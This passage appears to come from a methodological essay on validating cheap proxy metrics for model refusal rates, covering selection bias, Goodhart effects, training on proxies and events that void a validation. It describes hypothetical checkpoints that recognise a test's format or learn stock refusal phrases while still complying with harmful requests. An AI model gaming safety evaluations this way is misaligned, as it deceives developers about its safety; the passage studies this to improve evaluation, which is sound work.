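Suppose a training run produces checkpoints whose true refusal rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer estimates each rate with a proxy whose error also has a standard deviation of 2 points. She tests 100 checkpoints and picks the one with the highest score.

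If errors and true rates both follow normal distributions, the scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Real differences account for half the variance in the scores, so on average half of the winner's lead is real:

Winner's score: 80 + 2.51 × 2.83 ≈ 87.1%

Winner's true rate: 80 + 7.1 / 2 ≈ 83.5%

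If she requires a true rate of at least 85%, a checkpoint with the winner's score has only about a 15% chance of meeting the requirement, even though it appears to pass comfortably.

Testing the winner again with new questions corrects only the part of the error that came from the choice of questions. If half of the error variance comes from something lasting, such as a writing style that the judge likes, the second test would give 85.3% on average, still about 1.8 points too high, because the winner would keep its style.

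Even so, selection is useful in this example because the winner is better than a typical checkpoint, but selection doesn't always help. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur between proxy and goal (the tail of the gap's distribution). Depending on the tail, optimising the proxy too far can be useless, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harmful, which they call the strong form.

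A rare fault can make selection harmful. Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 has learned to recognise the test's format, and scores 100% but refuses only 50% of real harmful requests. The developer will select it whenever it is among the candidates, and the more checkpoints she tests, the more likely she is to include one like it.

| Checkpoints tested | Winner's average score without the fault | Winner's average true rate without the fault | Winner's average true rate with the fault |
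|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 84.4% | 82.2% | 81.9% |
| 100 | 87.1% | 83.5% | 80.4% |
| 1,000 | 89.2% | 84.6% | 62.7% |

With the fault, picking the best of 10 still helps, but picking the best of 1,000 is much worse than picking one at random. The developer would probably have missed the fault during validation, since a random set of 40 checkpoints has a 96% chance of containing none that have it.

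The risk of failures like this depends on why the proxy predicts the target. If the proxy is a fresh random sample of the real requests, a checkpoint can beat its true rate only by chance, and a larger sample reduces that error. When the proxy and the target only share a cause, a checkpoint can also score well because of anything else that affects the proxy, and strong selection favours such checkpoints. Selection may also remove most of the variation in the shared cause. If that cause is damage to the model, the remaining copies may all be only lightly damaged, and text quality may no longer predict refusal among them.

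### Training on the proxy

Training on a proxy is a more powerful form of selection than choosing among existing models, because the developer changes a model step by step to raise its score. This may produce models that would almost never have appeared otherwise, including ones that pass the test without being safe.

There is a good argument for rechecking a proxy after it is in use. The important quantity is the probability that a model that passes is safe, which depends on how common safe models are as well as on how well the test identifies them.

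Suppose half of a developer's models would be safe without training on the proxy, and the proxy passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, a model that passes is then 9 times as likely to be safe as unsafe, so it has a 90% chance of being safe. Now suppose she trains on the proxy until every model passes. The test no longer distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones, but if the training makes 95% of her models safe, she is still better off than with the 90% she would get by testing alone. She also saves money, because half of her models would fail the test without the training, and she may not be able to afford to discard a large one.

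The argument against training on the proxy is that the training might make only 70% of her models safe and teach the rest to pass. She would then be worse off, and she couldn't use the proxy to find that out, because every model would pass whether or not the training had worked.

The main question is whether training can more easily make a model safe or make it pass the test some other way. If the proxy is a large and constantly changing set of realistic harmful requests, refusing them may be the easiest way to pass. But if the proxy counts stock refusal phrases, a model can learn the phrases and comply anyway. Timing may also matter, because a weak model probably can't fake good behaviour. Training it early might give it real habits of refusal, while the same training might teach a more capable model to fake them.

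The developer can reasonably train on proxies that are close to the target and hold others back for measurement. She should not count a score as evidence of safety if she has trained on it. Training against one measure has sometimes weakened a held-out one, so she needs to check the held-out proxies against new results from the costly evaluation. She should also use them sparingly, because if she looks at them after every run and keeps the versions that score best, she is selecting on them too.

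A developer who never trains on a proxy still selects models for passing it if she discards those that fail and tries again until one passes. A better use of a failed test is to work out which part of her training method caused the failure and change it, although after many rounds of this the method itself will be adapted to the test.

### Events that void a validation

Random audits catch gradual changes, but some changes are known in advance. After any of the following, the developer should go back to the costly test for the affected cases until she has validated the proxy again:

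- **A new model family.** The proxy may miss failures in the new family that it caught in the old one, as the differences between Qwen and the other families in Kadadekar's audit suggest.
- **A new training method.** This includes new compression tools and any training on the proxy itself or on something similar. The new method may change the proxy's result without changing the target, or the reverse.
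- **New tools.** A model that gains a web browser, a memory or access to other agents can cause harm in ways that were impossible for the models in the validation.
- **A changed judge.** Even a better judge can make an old cutoff wrong. Suppose that after an upgrade the judge registers 95% of every true change instead of 85%. An update that the old judge scored at +2.7 points would now score about +3.0 and pass Schultzberg's threshold of 2.94, although the update itself is no better.
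- **A changed use.** A proxy that a developer validated for deciding which models to test first may not be good enough for deciding which ones to leave untested. The same applies if she starts using it to choose between versions of a model, because she is then selecting on its errors.
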